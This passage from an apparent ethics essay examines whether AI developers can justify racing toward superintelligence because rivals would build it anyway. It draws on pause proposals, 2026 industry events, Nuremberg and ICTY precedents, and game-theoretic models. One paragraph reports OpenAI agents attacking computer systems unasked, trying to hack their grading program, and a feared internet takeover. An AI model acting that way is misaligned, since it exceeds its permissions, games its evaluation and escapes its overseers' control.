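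Another of the paper's cases is closer to AI, because the person who would be harmed has done nothing wrong. A man is standing on a trap door above a crocodile swamp, and a villain is about to pull the lever. The man can save himself by shoving the villain away, but the villain will then knock over a bystander, who will lose two toes to a crocodile. Losing two toes is a much smaller harm than dying, so the man may shove him. But if a rescuer can and will push the villain away without touching the bystander, the man may not.

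On the agent-centered reading, a developer has to consider only its own options. If racing is its least harmful way to reduce the danger from its rival, it may race, even if the government is about to stop the whole industry. On the target-centered reading, it also has to consider what governments and other companies will do. Suppose another careful company is already competing with a system that poses a 10 percent risk. A developer whose system poses a 15 percent risk may then be adding danger without any benefit, even though its system is safer than the reckless rival's.

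The target-centered reading is less demanding than it may seem, because the rescuer must be willing to act as well as able. A developer's work can still be necessary if a government could ban superintelligence but won't. The developer may also be unable to tell what the government will do. A victim who can't know that a rescuer will come is permitted, in the evidence-relative sense, to defend himself, even if the rescuer was on her way.

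But the paper adds that people in this position may have a duty to reduce the uncertainty by persuading the rescuer to act, unless this would be unreasonably burdensome. In its example, country A could stop a rogue state only by a war that would kill many innocent people, while country B could stop it by diplomatic pressure. If A could persuade B to apply the pressure, A's war may be unnecessary. So a developer can't simply cite governments' inaction if it could have done something to change that.

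The requirement compares ways of reaching one goal and does not choose between goals, so a developer might try to escape it by redescribing its goal. If the goal is for a democracy to build superintelligence before China does, a worldwide halt isn't a way of achieving it. But the replacement defense justifies the danger a developer creates by pointing to the greater danger from its rival, so the relevant goal is to make people safer. The developer can still cite cures for diseases when it argues that its work is proportionate.

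### Between racing and closing down

A developer that wants to avoid racing has at least five alternatives to closing down, and it can combine several of them.

The developer could pause unilaterally, meaning it would stop advancing its models whatever its rivals did. It could keep some income by selling its existing models, but customers would begin to leave as rivals overtook it. Pausing would avoid both the danger from its next system and the pressure that system would put on rivals to move faster. If a leading company gave up so much money, governments would also have a strong reason to believe its warnings.

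Some people worry that such a stop would last forever and deprive the world of AI's benefits. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk is small. She compares people with this worry to a man on fire who won't let you put him out because he might never get warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it.

A developer can make a pause conditional in two ways. It can promise to stop if its rivals stop, in which case it gives up almost nothing unless they agree. Or it can stop for a time and resume if they don't follow. It would then lose part of its lead, but its rivals would have an actual pause to respond to.

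The developer could also stay a step behind, building only what others have already built. A follower doesn't set the pace of development, but it earns less, finds it harder to recruit, and can't study the most advanced systems first-hand unless a rival lets it. In a note to his November essay, Amodei conceded that Anthropic's strategy of getting other companies to copy its good practices would still work to some extent, though less powerfully, if Anthropic were not the leader.

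Another option is to move staff from making models more capable to making them safer. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes safety progress, the ability to make AI safely, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Moving staff helps with both, since the developer learns more about safety and its capabilities grow more slowly. The developer gives up some products and some speed. In the extreme case, it would build no frontier models and would publish safety methods for others to use.

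Finally, the developer could press for binding rules. Lobbying is cheap for a large company, although the rules themselves may be expensive. The possible gain is much larger than anything one company could achieve by itself, as Gan showed by comparing a single lab's slowdown with a common speed limit. Anthropic has asked for such rules, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws requiring developers to publish their safety practices are no longer enough. But a company can lobby and race at the same time, so its lobbying does not show that racing is necessary.

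The table shows the effects of these options in the worked example. The effects are invented, like the other figures, and we assume a developer that stays behind the frontier never finishes first.

| What the developer does | Assumed effect | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Closes down | None on the rival | 27% |
| Races | As in the starting figures | 25% |
| Stays behind the frontier | The rival copies some of its methods, and its risk falls from 30% to 28% | 25.2% |
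| Does only safety research | The rival's risk falls from 30% to 27% | 24.3% |
| Stops building and campaigns for rules | The chance that the rival builds falls from 90% to 80% | 24% |
| Pauses, and resumes if nobody follows | There is a 25% chance that others follow, which cuts the total risk to 10%; otherwise the developer resumes and finishes first only 40% of the time | 22.8% |

Slightly less hopeful assumptions would make racing the best option. If safety research cut the rival's risk only to 28 percent, for example, it would do no better than staying behind. Amodei could also reply that rivals copy Anthropic because it is a leader and would ignore a company that only published papers. That is possible, but a defender would have to show it.

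Someone who believes in constraints also cares about who causes the risk, not just the total. The developer's own system contributes 7.5 of the 25 percentage points of risk if the developer races and none if it stays behind, yet staying behind raises the total by only 0.2 points. It is hard to believe that a company must expose everyone to a 7.5 percent risk of being killed by its own system to lower the total risk by 0.2 points.

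The conditional pause does best in the table because the developer can change its mind. If nobody follows, the total risk returns to 27 percent, the same as if it had never joined. With these figures, the pause is safer than racing if the chance that others follow is above about 12 percent. If their agreement would cut the total risk only to 20 percent, that chance would have to be above 29 percent.

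### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

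They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down. They gave a version of the replacement argument as their reason, writing that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort would work only if it was international and could make things worse if done badly.

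Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This may well be true, but the necessity requirement concerns what a developer can do, so someone who runs an AI company can't cite his own unwillingness to stop as proof that he has no alternative. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, came closer to accepting this when he wrote that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

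In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack into the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

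Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He came to think that even one or two extra years of research into making AI behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. This concession matters for the necessity requirement, because it means a slowdown could protect people rather than just postpone the danger.

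He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, check that it kept its safety promises, and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said "pacing" did not mean halting training.

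Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. They don't slow anything down, but Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, since a company that has promised to stop if its rivals stop needs to know whether they have. He left the slowdown itself to the later steps. Companies might be unable to take the second step without government support, because some of the most useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult.

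Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the guidance of the leading company. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also argues that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI. One company should not set the pace for all the others, but that doesn't give any company a reason not to slow its own development.

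By November the evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and the White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company needed the time mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. He denied that an incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

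A commenter on the same post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The company promised to try a 14-day wait before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic could afford the delay. It had gone public eleven days earlier and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), but that is not the same as delaying a training run.

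The delay may achieve very little by itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thought this was a slight underestimate. The 14-day waiting period would do more if the company kept to it while AI was speeding up its own development. It would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day period would put off the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months, though Lifland stressed that these estimates were highly uncertain.

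The six-week delay is small, but it matters for the replacement defense because it shows that competition leaves a developer some room to slow down. Anthropic, a leading company, slowed part of its work without a law, a treaty or a matching promise from its rivals, and it did not expect to drop out of the race as a result. The delay does not show whether rivals would join a longer pause, because Anthropic presented it as a way to meet its own standards and not as an offer to its rivals.

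According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also argued that America has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, which weakens the claim that the danger from China makes racing necessary. If export controls can slow China without endangering anyone, a developer has to explain what its own speed adds.

### The dispute over stopping alone

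In October, Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) criticized the idea that a careful company should simply stop, which he named after its slogan, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He described its supporters as believing that companies worried about AI have to stop even if the race will continue without them, that worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should restrict AI on their own. He complained that they have no plan for what happens if nobody else stops.

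Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A and hopes would last for decades. Under Plan C, his backup if governments fail to agree, the companies that take the danger seriously would get as far ahead of the careless ones as they could. They would stop together on the brink of superintelligence and use their lead for safety research, with help from their very advanced AI. A six-month lead would give them six months for this work. They would release superintelligence at the last moment before a careless company overtook them. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one.

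Scott Alexander argues that stopping now would use up the careful companies' lead too early. If they stop today and the race goes on, careless companies will reach the brink of dangerous AI first and may not stop at all. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagreed with much of Alexander's post but accepted what he called its strongest point, that a global pause may well fail and the world needs a backup.

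This argument is a good one against a company that would stop for good and do nothing else. But Plan C depends on companies stopping when their technology is worth the most, after years of promising investors that they will lead. Until they stop, it is hard to tell a company following Plan C from one that is merely racing. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thought Plan C was much the same as an openly nationalistic call to win the race, since in both the supposed good guys speed up to get ahead of the bad guys.

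Alexander replied that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). His second is for the most safety-minded companies to agree on one among themselves, though he accepted that they might fail to. This answers the charge that he is indifferent between pausing and racing. It also means a company can't use his argument to defend racing unless it has seriously tried to reach an agreement.

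Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied to Alexander on November 3 in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of unilateral pauses and had admitted this deep into his post. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research too. It moves the staff who did this work to safety research and products rather than dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

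This is a conditional pause, the kind in the last row of the table. Alexander's main complaint doesn't apply to it because it includes a plan for what happens if the race continues. It also wouldn't use up the whole lead. A company six months ahead that pauses for six weeks still has about four and a half months left for safety research later.

Irving and Alexander also disagreed about which kind of pause is easier to get. Irving argued that stopping first can be easier for a company than promising to stop if its rivals do. To keep such a promise, a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped and how they would react to its own moves, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A company that stops first can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, then adapt the definition as others join.

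Irving is right about the start of a pause, but his version has the same difficulty at the end. The paused company has to decide whether its rivals have declined to follow or are still undecided. Investors will press it to conclude that they have declined, while campaigners will ask for another month. The company could avoid some of this by announcing at the start how long it will wait and what it would count as following.

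Mowshowitz thought the practical differences between the two sides were smaller than they appeared. He argued that extreme demands to stop could damage the backup plan, but he expected, though he was unsure, that reasonable ones would help both plans on balance. He also put the burden of proof on the builders, arguing that anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

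Lifland and his colleagues proposed a similar pause for a whole country. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. They disagree with Amodei's suggestion that the right choices can make the risks very small, because they think this would take many years of slowdown and America's lead over China is much shorter.

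A country would lose less than a company by pausing. Amodei put America's lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, while a leading American company's lead over its nearest competitor may be only weeks. A three-month pause might therefore put the company behind its competitor but use up only part of the country's lead. This gives companies a reason to want their government to act first, though a shorter pause by one company could still be useful.

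### Dismissing an option that nobody has tried

No leading company has yet carried out the pause that Irving describes, so nobody knows whether it would work. If a developer says it had to race because a pause would have been pointless, nobody can prove it wrong.

The necessity requirement rules out a harmful act only if a less harmful alternative has a real chance of success, and people may rely on good evidence that it has none. Someone with an attacker running at them, for example, need not beg for mercy before using force. Likewise, a developer with solid evidence that its rivals would respond to a pause by speeding up, as they can in Gan's model, would not have to try pausing first.

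However, the evidence doesn't clearly predict failure. In both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, rivals also slow down under other conditions. The heads of two rival companies responded favorably to Amodei's call for a slowdown, and senior researchers at several others signed the July statement. Some of them may not have meant it. But a company that claims the chance of others following is below 12 percent needs a better reason than its own pessimism, especially when it would profit from that pessimism.

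*Necessity and Other-Defence* considers an uncertain alternative to self-defense, which is to accept extra risk and rely on a possible rescuer. The paper proposes that it may be harder to require this of a victim when the threat to him is severe, and easier when defending himself would badly hurt other people. With AI these considerations conflict, because the rival's system and the developer's own could both kill everyone.

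A six-week trial pause could be disastrous if a reckless rival is a month from finishing, but if the rival is two years away, the pause does little harm because the developer can still catch up afterward. A company that takes the replacement defense seriously should therefore try the pause early. If it waits until there is no time left, it will be right that it has no alternative, but it could have had one by pausing sooner.

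A developer that made an honest attempt and found that nobody followed would be in a much stronger position, because its claim that racing was necessary would rest on what its rivals did rather than on a guess about them. A developer that didn't try could still be justified in the evidence-relative sense if it had good evidence that its rivals would refuse, even if they would in fact have agreed. A developer that never looked into the question has neither defense.

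Anthropic could start the experiment without first taking a long pause. It could announce that its delay will continue past January if certain rivals also stop training and let outside evaluators confirm that they have. Its lawyers would have to check that the offer was legal, and the government might have to approve it. If the rivals refused, Anthropic could resume on the date it had already planned, so making the offer would not have delayed it further.

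## How criminal law has treated the same plea

People on trial for mass killing and persecution have also argued that someone else would have done the same thing or worse. The judges heard lawyers argue both sides and had to explain why the plea failed, and some of their reasons also apply to people who have committed no crime. No ruling on the plea decides whether an AI company is liable, however. Building advanced AI is generally legal, and AI developers don't intend to kill anyone, whereas the defendants in the two main cases took part in deliberate killing.

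### A minister who feared his successor

Franz Schlegelberger, a judge and author of several law books, ran Germany's Ministry of Justice from January 1941 until he resigned in August 1942. An American court in Nuremberg, Military Tribunal III, tried him in 1947 with other Nazi judges and officials in the Justice Case. Its *Opinion and Judgment* describes his crimes. He drafted the basis of a law that set harsher criminal rules for Poles and Jews in the territories Germany had annexed. He signed the decree that made German courts try the victims of "Night and Fog", Hitler's program of secret arrests in occupied countries. At Hitler's request, he ordered the murder of a Jewish man named Luftgas.

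Schlegelberger answered that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and the police, had been trying to take over the justice system, and that his own resignation would have put a worse man in his post. Most of the other defendants made some version of this claim. It is the mitigation version of the replacement defense in an unusually simple form, because only one person could head the ministry at a time.

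The tribunal conceded that there was "much truth" in Schlegelberger's prediction. Under his successor, Otto Thierack, the police took over the work of the courts and murdered untold thousands of Jews and political prisoners. Although the tribunal accepted that the replacement was worse, it rejected the defense and convicted Schlegelberger of war crimes and crimes against humanity.

The tribunal's main reason for rejecting the plea was that Schlegelberger had protected the ministry by making it do what the Nazi leaders demanded. He and his colleagues "took over the dirty work", using the courts to exterminate Jews and Poles, terrorize occupied countries and wipe out political opposition. The tribunal called it "cold comfort to the survivors" that the courts killed fewer people than the police did. It also thought that corrupting the courts harmed the state in a way that open atrocities do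 not. And it suggested that he had prepared the way for Thierack, asking why the police couldn't kill tens of thousands if judges could kill thousands.

This last reason should matter even to someone who judges actions only by their results. Schlegelberger's own conduct had made Thierack's crimes easier to commit, yet he compared himself with Thierack as if those crimes had nothing to do with him. The worked example has a milder form of the same problem, because the careful developer makes its rival hastier.

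The remark about the survivors matters more to people who believe in constraints. Someone whom Schlegelberger's courts had wronged could complain about him even if Thierack would have wronged many more people. The "thousands" and "tens of thousands" echo a Bible verse and are not a count. But taken literally, they would make the replacement ten times as deadly, a far larger gap than that between a 20 percent and a 15 percent risk.

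A careful AI developer can fairly say that its position is very different from Schlegelberger's. He helped persecute people because of their ancestry, and he could show little good that came from his staying. When officials discussed deporting people with two Jewish grandparents, he proposed letting those able to have children choose sterilization instead. Oskar Schindler, by contrast, could point to the people he had saved. The judgment therefore leaves room for someone who stays in a bad system and demonstrably protects people.

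But good intentions alone don't make a developer like Schindler. The tribunal believed that Schlegelberger "loathed the evil that he did", but this didn't help him because he had kept his feelings apart from his conduct. A chief executive who sincerely dreads superintelligence still has to show that the company builds it more safely than its rivals would. Famous Trials' *A Commentary on the Justice Trial* adds that a man of Schlegelberger's stature lent the Nazi regime credibility by remaining in office. A company with a reputation for caution may similarly make its whole industry look more responsible than it is, which is another harm to weigh against the good it does.

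### Victims who would have died anyway

On July 16, 1995, a few days after Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica, a firing squad killed about 1,200 unarmed Muslim men and boys at a farm near Pilica in eastern Bosnia. The victims arrived on some twenty buses, and the soldiers shot them in groups of ten for five hours. One of the soldiers, Dražen Erdemović, was 23 and had a wife and a nine-month-old son. He thought he had killed about seventy people. He said he had refused at first, and that the others had told him to line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them.

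If Erdemović had chosen to die, the rest of the squad would almost certainly have killed the same people. He could therefore offer the no-difference version of the replacement defense, and add that he would have been killed for refusing.

Dražen Erdemović pleaded guilty before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, which sentenced him to ten years in prison. In *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1997), the appeals judges ruled three to two that duress is not a complete defense for a soldier who kills innocent people. They also found that he had not properly understood his plea and sent the case back so he could plead again. He then pleaded guilty to a war crime instead of a crime against humanity, and the court reduced his sentence to five years.

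In a joint ICTY opinion, two of the three judges in the majority, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, found that the world's legal systems disagree about whether duress can be a defense to murder. Most countries with codes in the European tradition allow it, at least in theory, as a defense to any crime, while England and most countries that follow its common law refuse it for murder. They therefore considered how each rule would work in war. They reasoned that if threats excused killing, a commander could give his men immunity by threatening to shoot them. They also thought that soldiers, who accept the risk of a violent death, should resist threats more firmly than civilians.

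The judges then considered an exception for victims who were certain to die. After the Second World War, an Italian court had acquitted a man called Masetti, who organized the execution of two partisans under duress, because his own death would not have saved them. McDonald and Vohrah called this approach a "half-way house". It would acquit a soldier whose victims would have died anyway but convict a father who killed strangers to save his child, even if any ordinary parent would have done the same. They refused to weigh lives against each other, and accepted that the law might have good reason to deny a complete defense even to someone who killed one person to save ten.

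This is stricter than most people's view of the trolley case. But McDonald and Vohrah could take a strict view of guilt because the sentence could still be lenient. They thought someone who killed under a threat of death was less blameworthy, even though the killing was not permissible, so a court should reduce his sentence and in a suitable case impose no punishment.

Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, argued that duress can sometimes be a complete defense to killing. Antonio Cassese, who presided over the appeal, set four conditions:

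1. The accused faced an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb.
2. He had no adequate way of averting it.
3. His crime was not disproportionate to the threat.
4. He had not voluntarily brought the situation about.

Killing an innocent person usually fails the third condition, because a judge can't say that one death is a lesser evil than another. Cassese thought the comparison changes if the victims will die whatever the accused does. He imagined a driver who doesn't know that he is taking prisoners to their execution. When he arrives, the executioners want to keep him from testifying against them, so they order him to shoot a prisoner or be shot himself. If he refuses, the prisoner still dies and so does he. Cassese didn't think the law could demand this sacrifice, since it would save nobody.

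Cassese's argument is stronger than the majority made it look. The father who kills to save his child takes a life that would otherwise have continued, while the driver does not, and that is a reason to treat them differently. But Cassese's exception is narrow, because it must be highly probable, if not certain, that others would have carried out the killing. A court might find the claim that the victims would have died anyway too speculative, or conclude that the accused had not done all he could to save them.

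An AI developer would not qualify even under the dissent. Nobody threatens to kill its executives if they stop, and losing customers is not a severe threat to life or limb. The developer might say that its rival's system threatens everyone's life, including its own employees', but that threat is hardly immediate. The people the developer endangers are also not already doomed, since they would probably survive if it abstained. Cassese's exception would not cover Jim either, because, unlike the driver, he faces no threat to himself.

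Erdemović's own story also tests the no-difference version. He said that he later opposed an order to help kill about 500 men in a public building in Pilica, and avoided taking part because three comrades supported him. By his account, other soldiers killed the men anyway. His refusal saved nobody, but few people would say that he therefore had no reason to refuse. A soldier who could not safely disobey alone could do so once others joined him, which is a reason to look for allies before concluding that refusal is impossible.

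### The choice of evils

Duress concerns people who act under threats. American lawyers have a different defense, necessity or "choice of evils", for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. Its best-known version is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 for legislatures to use as a model. Under that section, as the encyclopedia entry *Justification* and Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* show, conduct that someone believes necessary to avoid a harm or evil is justified if:

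- the harm or evil is greater than the one that the law defining the offense is meant to prevent;
- no other provision deals with the specific situation; and
- the legislature has not plainly shown that it wants to exclude the defense.

The defense could in principle apply to a company, since the *Model Penal Code* (UMKC School of Law) defines "actor" to include corporations where relevant. In one respect it is easier to satisfy than the lesser-evil justification that philosophers discuss, because the harm avoided need only be greater, not much greater. If a developer's work broke some law and a court accepted the figures in the worked example, the developer would have removed slightly more risk than it added, which might be enough.

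Understanding Criminal Law's *§ 22.05 Model Penal Code* (2022) explains, however, that a judge or jury, not the person who acted, determines which harm is the lesser. The developer's honest belief counts in judging whether its act was necessary, a condition that resembles the ethical necessity requirement, but not in judging whether it chose the lesser harm. A legislature can also settle the matter in advance. If Congress banned the training of superintelligence after hearing that foreign rivals might continue, an American company could not easily claim that those rivals justified breaking the ban.

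Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defense, and that the states with one restrict it significantly. Hawaii's version is nearly the same as the Code's but requires the harm to be imminent, which would be hard to show if a rival were several years from finishing. Hoffheimer calls the Code's version "bad law almost everywhere", so it is useful mainly as a careful attempt to say when a greater danger justifies a crime.

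### Emergencies of one's own making

The Code limits the defense for anyone who was reckless or negligent in causing the emergency or in judging that the act was necessary. They can't use it against a charge for which that degree of fault is enough to convict. A person is reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed.

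Suppose a reckless camper starts a forest fire that threatens a village. He saves the village by burning a firebreak, knowing that this will kill a hermit who lives in the way. He can argue that he chose the lesser evil if prosecutors charge him with knowingly killing the hermit, but not if they charge him with manslaughter, for which recklessness is enough. A camper who started the fire through negligence would lose the defense only against charges for which negligence is enough, such as negligent homicide.

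This limit matters for AI because developers don't intend to kill anyone or expect with certainty that they will. The charges most likely to fit a disaster would be based on recklessness or negligence, which are the charges the limit covers. A developer that had recklessly helped to start a race, or recklessly exaggerated the danger from its rivals, could lose the defense against those charges.

Some laws are stricter. In Delaware, according to Pocket Law's *Justification*, the emergency must have arisen "through no fault of the defendant", and the harm avoided must clearly outweigh the harm done. Cassese likewise wanted a new trial to establish whether Erdemović had voluntarily joined a unit he knew, or should have known, intended to commit war crimes. If he had, or if he had later learned of its purpose and failed to leave, he could not have pleaded duress. Cassese cited a German court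 that rejected a duress plea from an officer of the SA, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force, who had helped attack synagogues in 1938. The officer knew the party's methods when he took his post, so he should have expected such orders.

According to Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, criminal law mostly denies a defense to people who created the conditions for it, but most theorists would allow the defense and punish them for creating those conditions. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander (2021) sides with the theorists in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, arguing that we should judge a person's culpability separately for each time they acted. Someone can be blameless for the later act and still culpable for the earlier one. He thinks the Model Penal Code gets this nearly right.

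Cassese mentions an example from 1816, when survivors on the raft of the French ship *Méduse* killed and ate some of their companions. The authorities did not prosecute them, but they did prosecute the captain for causing the wreck and abandoning the ship. An AI developer may resemble both the captain and the survivors, having helped to cause the danger it now has to deal with.

Judging the two acts separately seems fairer than denying the defense outright, because punishing the camper for burning the firebreak would give him a reason to let the village burn. He would still be responsible for starting the original fire. Similarly, an AI company could be right to build today while its founders still had to answer for helping to start the race.

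### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI the following year, partly so that Google would not be first. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Competition grew when Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and again when Musk later founded xAI. OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman now work at two more competing AI companies.

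A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* thought that OpenAI's founding had greatly intensified the race, because DeepMind had no real competition before then. If that is right, OpenAI's founders helped create the emergency that AI developers now cite. Anthropic's founders may have contributed twice, first by helping to build OpenAI and then by competing with it.

However, the Code's limit applies only if the founders were reckless or negligent in causing the race, and they can reply that they did not foresee what would happen. In 2015, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product, and few people expected AI companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing within about a decade.

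Their emails suggest that they foresaw some of it. Musk expected from the start to compete with much larger companies. He objected to a plan to raise $100 million and wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the organization's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The founders therefore knew that their work could become dangerous and planned a precaution. But it applied only to what OpenAI might release. It would not have stopped OpenAI's progress from making Google hurry or inspiring new competitors, and these emails do not show whether the founders considered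 that risk.

Anthropic's founders had less excuse than OpenAI's for overlooking the effect of adding another company to the race. They could better foresee it because they had watched OpenAI, founded partly out of fear of a rival, become a rival that others feared. But OpenAI, Google and others were already racing when Anthropic's founders left, so OpenAI's founders caused more of the emergency and are probably more responsible for the race.

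The founders also reply that the race would have happened anyway. Musk's comparison with Google and Facebook gives this some support, since it shows that large companies were already spending heavily on AI. But this reply is the replacement defense again, applied to the decision to found the company, and it needs evidence about conditions at the time. The number of companies racing in 2026 proves little about what would have happened without OpenAI, because OpenAI may be one of the reasons there are so many.

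In the worked example, if the careful developer abstains now, a rival has a 90 percent chance of building the technology, and the total risk is 27 percent. Suppose that chance would have been only 60 percent if the developer had never existed, because its early success drew the rival into the field. The total risk would then have been 18 percent, so the developer's founding added nine percentage points, and joining the race now removes two. If the chance would have been 88 percent without the developer, its founding added only 0.6 points. Together, the two decisions reduce the total risk only if a rival would have had more than about an 83 percent chance of building the technology without the developer.

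An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2026 did not start the race, and neither did a chief executive hired from outside the industry. Unlike founders who still run their companies, both can point to the danger from rivals without having to explain how those rivals came to exist.

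## What follows when every developer can say the same

Any leading AI company could use the replacement defense, since each is a rival that the others could cite as a danger. If the defense justifies one company in building dangerous AI, it seems to justify all of them, and together they produce the race that each gives as its reason for building.

### Two developers with the same belief

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and both are sincere. Each thinks its own system would carry a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and the other's would carry a 30 percent risk, or 35 percent in a race. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, so A puts the total risk at 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 35, or 25 percent. B does the same calculation from its side and also gets 25 percent. The table shows the total risk, first by A's estimates and then by B's.

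| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0% / 0% | 30% / 15% |
| A builds | 15% / 30% | 25% / 25% |

If A expects B to build, A will build too, because it thinks this lowers the risk from 30 percent to 25. B reasons the same way about A. Each is right about the second premise, that someone else will build the technology, but only because the other has accepted the same argument.

But A and B can't both be right about who is more careful. If A is right, B believes it is lowering the risk from 30 percent to 25 when it is raising the risk from 15 percent to 25. If each is as careless as its rival thinks, each raises the risk from 30 percent to 35.

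If racing makes neither developer safer, at most one of the two can be lowering the risk by joining. When both build, the total risk is an average of their two risks, and an average can't be lower than both of them. The exception is a race in which developers make each other safer, for example by copying each other's precautions, which is how Amodei expects Anthropic to help.

The extra reason to race that Tan called the "saviour premium" disappears when A and B both think either system would carry a 30 percent risk if built alone and a 35 percent risk in a race. A developer that cared only about the risk would then abstain whatever the other did.

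### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

If A and B care only about the risk, they are in a trust dilemma. This game has two stable outcomes, one where both build and one where both abstain, and both players prefer the second. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. That description doesn't fit A and B, because each would rather abstain if the other abstained.

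If p is the chance that B abstains, A's expected risk is 30(1 − p) if it abstains and 15p + 25(1 − p) if it builds. Abstaining is therefore safer whenever A thinks B is more than 25 percent likely to abstain.

The game changes if the developers also want to win. Suppose each developer values the prize as much as avoiding a certain number of percentage points of risk. A developer that builds alone gets the whole prize, and one that races gets half on average.

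| Value of the prize, in points of risk | Type of game | What each developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 15 | Trust dilemma | Abstains if it is confident enough that the other will |
| 15 to 50 | Prisoner's dilemma | Builds whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither built |
| More than 50 | Deadlock | Builds, and prefers a race to a world in which neither builds |

A developer that calls its situation a prisoner's dilemma therefore admits that it would keep building even if its only rival stopped. It may have a good reason, such as hoping to cure diseases. But that is a benefit of the technology, and the replacement defense was not supposed to depend on the technology's benefits.

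*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* shows how easily one type of game can turn into another. In each round of the race, a player who developed unsafely against a safe opponent earned 2.4, while the safe player earned 0.6. Two unsafe players earned 2 each and two safe players earned 1 each, so each round was a Deadlock. But the danger from unsafe development built up over the race. When the maximum risk was above about 13 percent, two safe players could expect to earn more in total than two unsafe ones, which made the race as a whole a social dilemma.

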